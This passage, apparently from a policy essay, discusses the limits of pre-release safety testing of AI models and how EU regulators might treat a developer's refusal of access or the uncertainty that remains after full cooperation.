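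Where developers don't have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, a qualified test result may have little effect. Brundage and colleagues say that a few weeks of limited testing can't reliably detect abilities that take sophisticated elicitation, or anything a company deliberately conceals. A testing body could publish that warning, and the developer could still release the model. The EU could let an unexplained refusal of access count towards the "serious and substantiated concern" that the European Commission needs before it can order a developer to reduce a risk.

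An adverse inference also can't settle a case in which the developer has cooperated fully. If the regulator had all the access it wanted and the score was still 44 percent with a margin of 8 points, the developer would have withheld nothing. The regulator could test the model on 300 more computers to narrow the margin. But if the remaining doubt was about abilities that no known method could draw out, the regulator would have to decide how much of that risk the public should bear.
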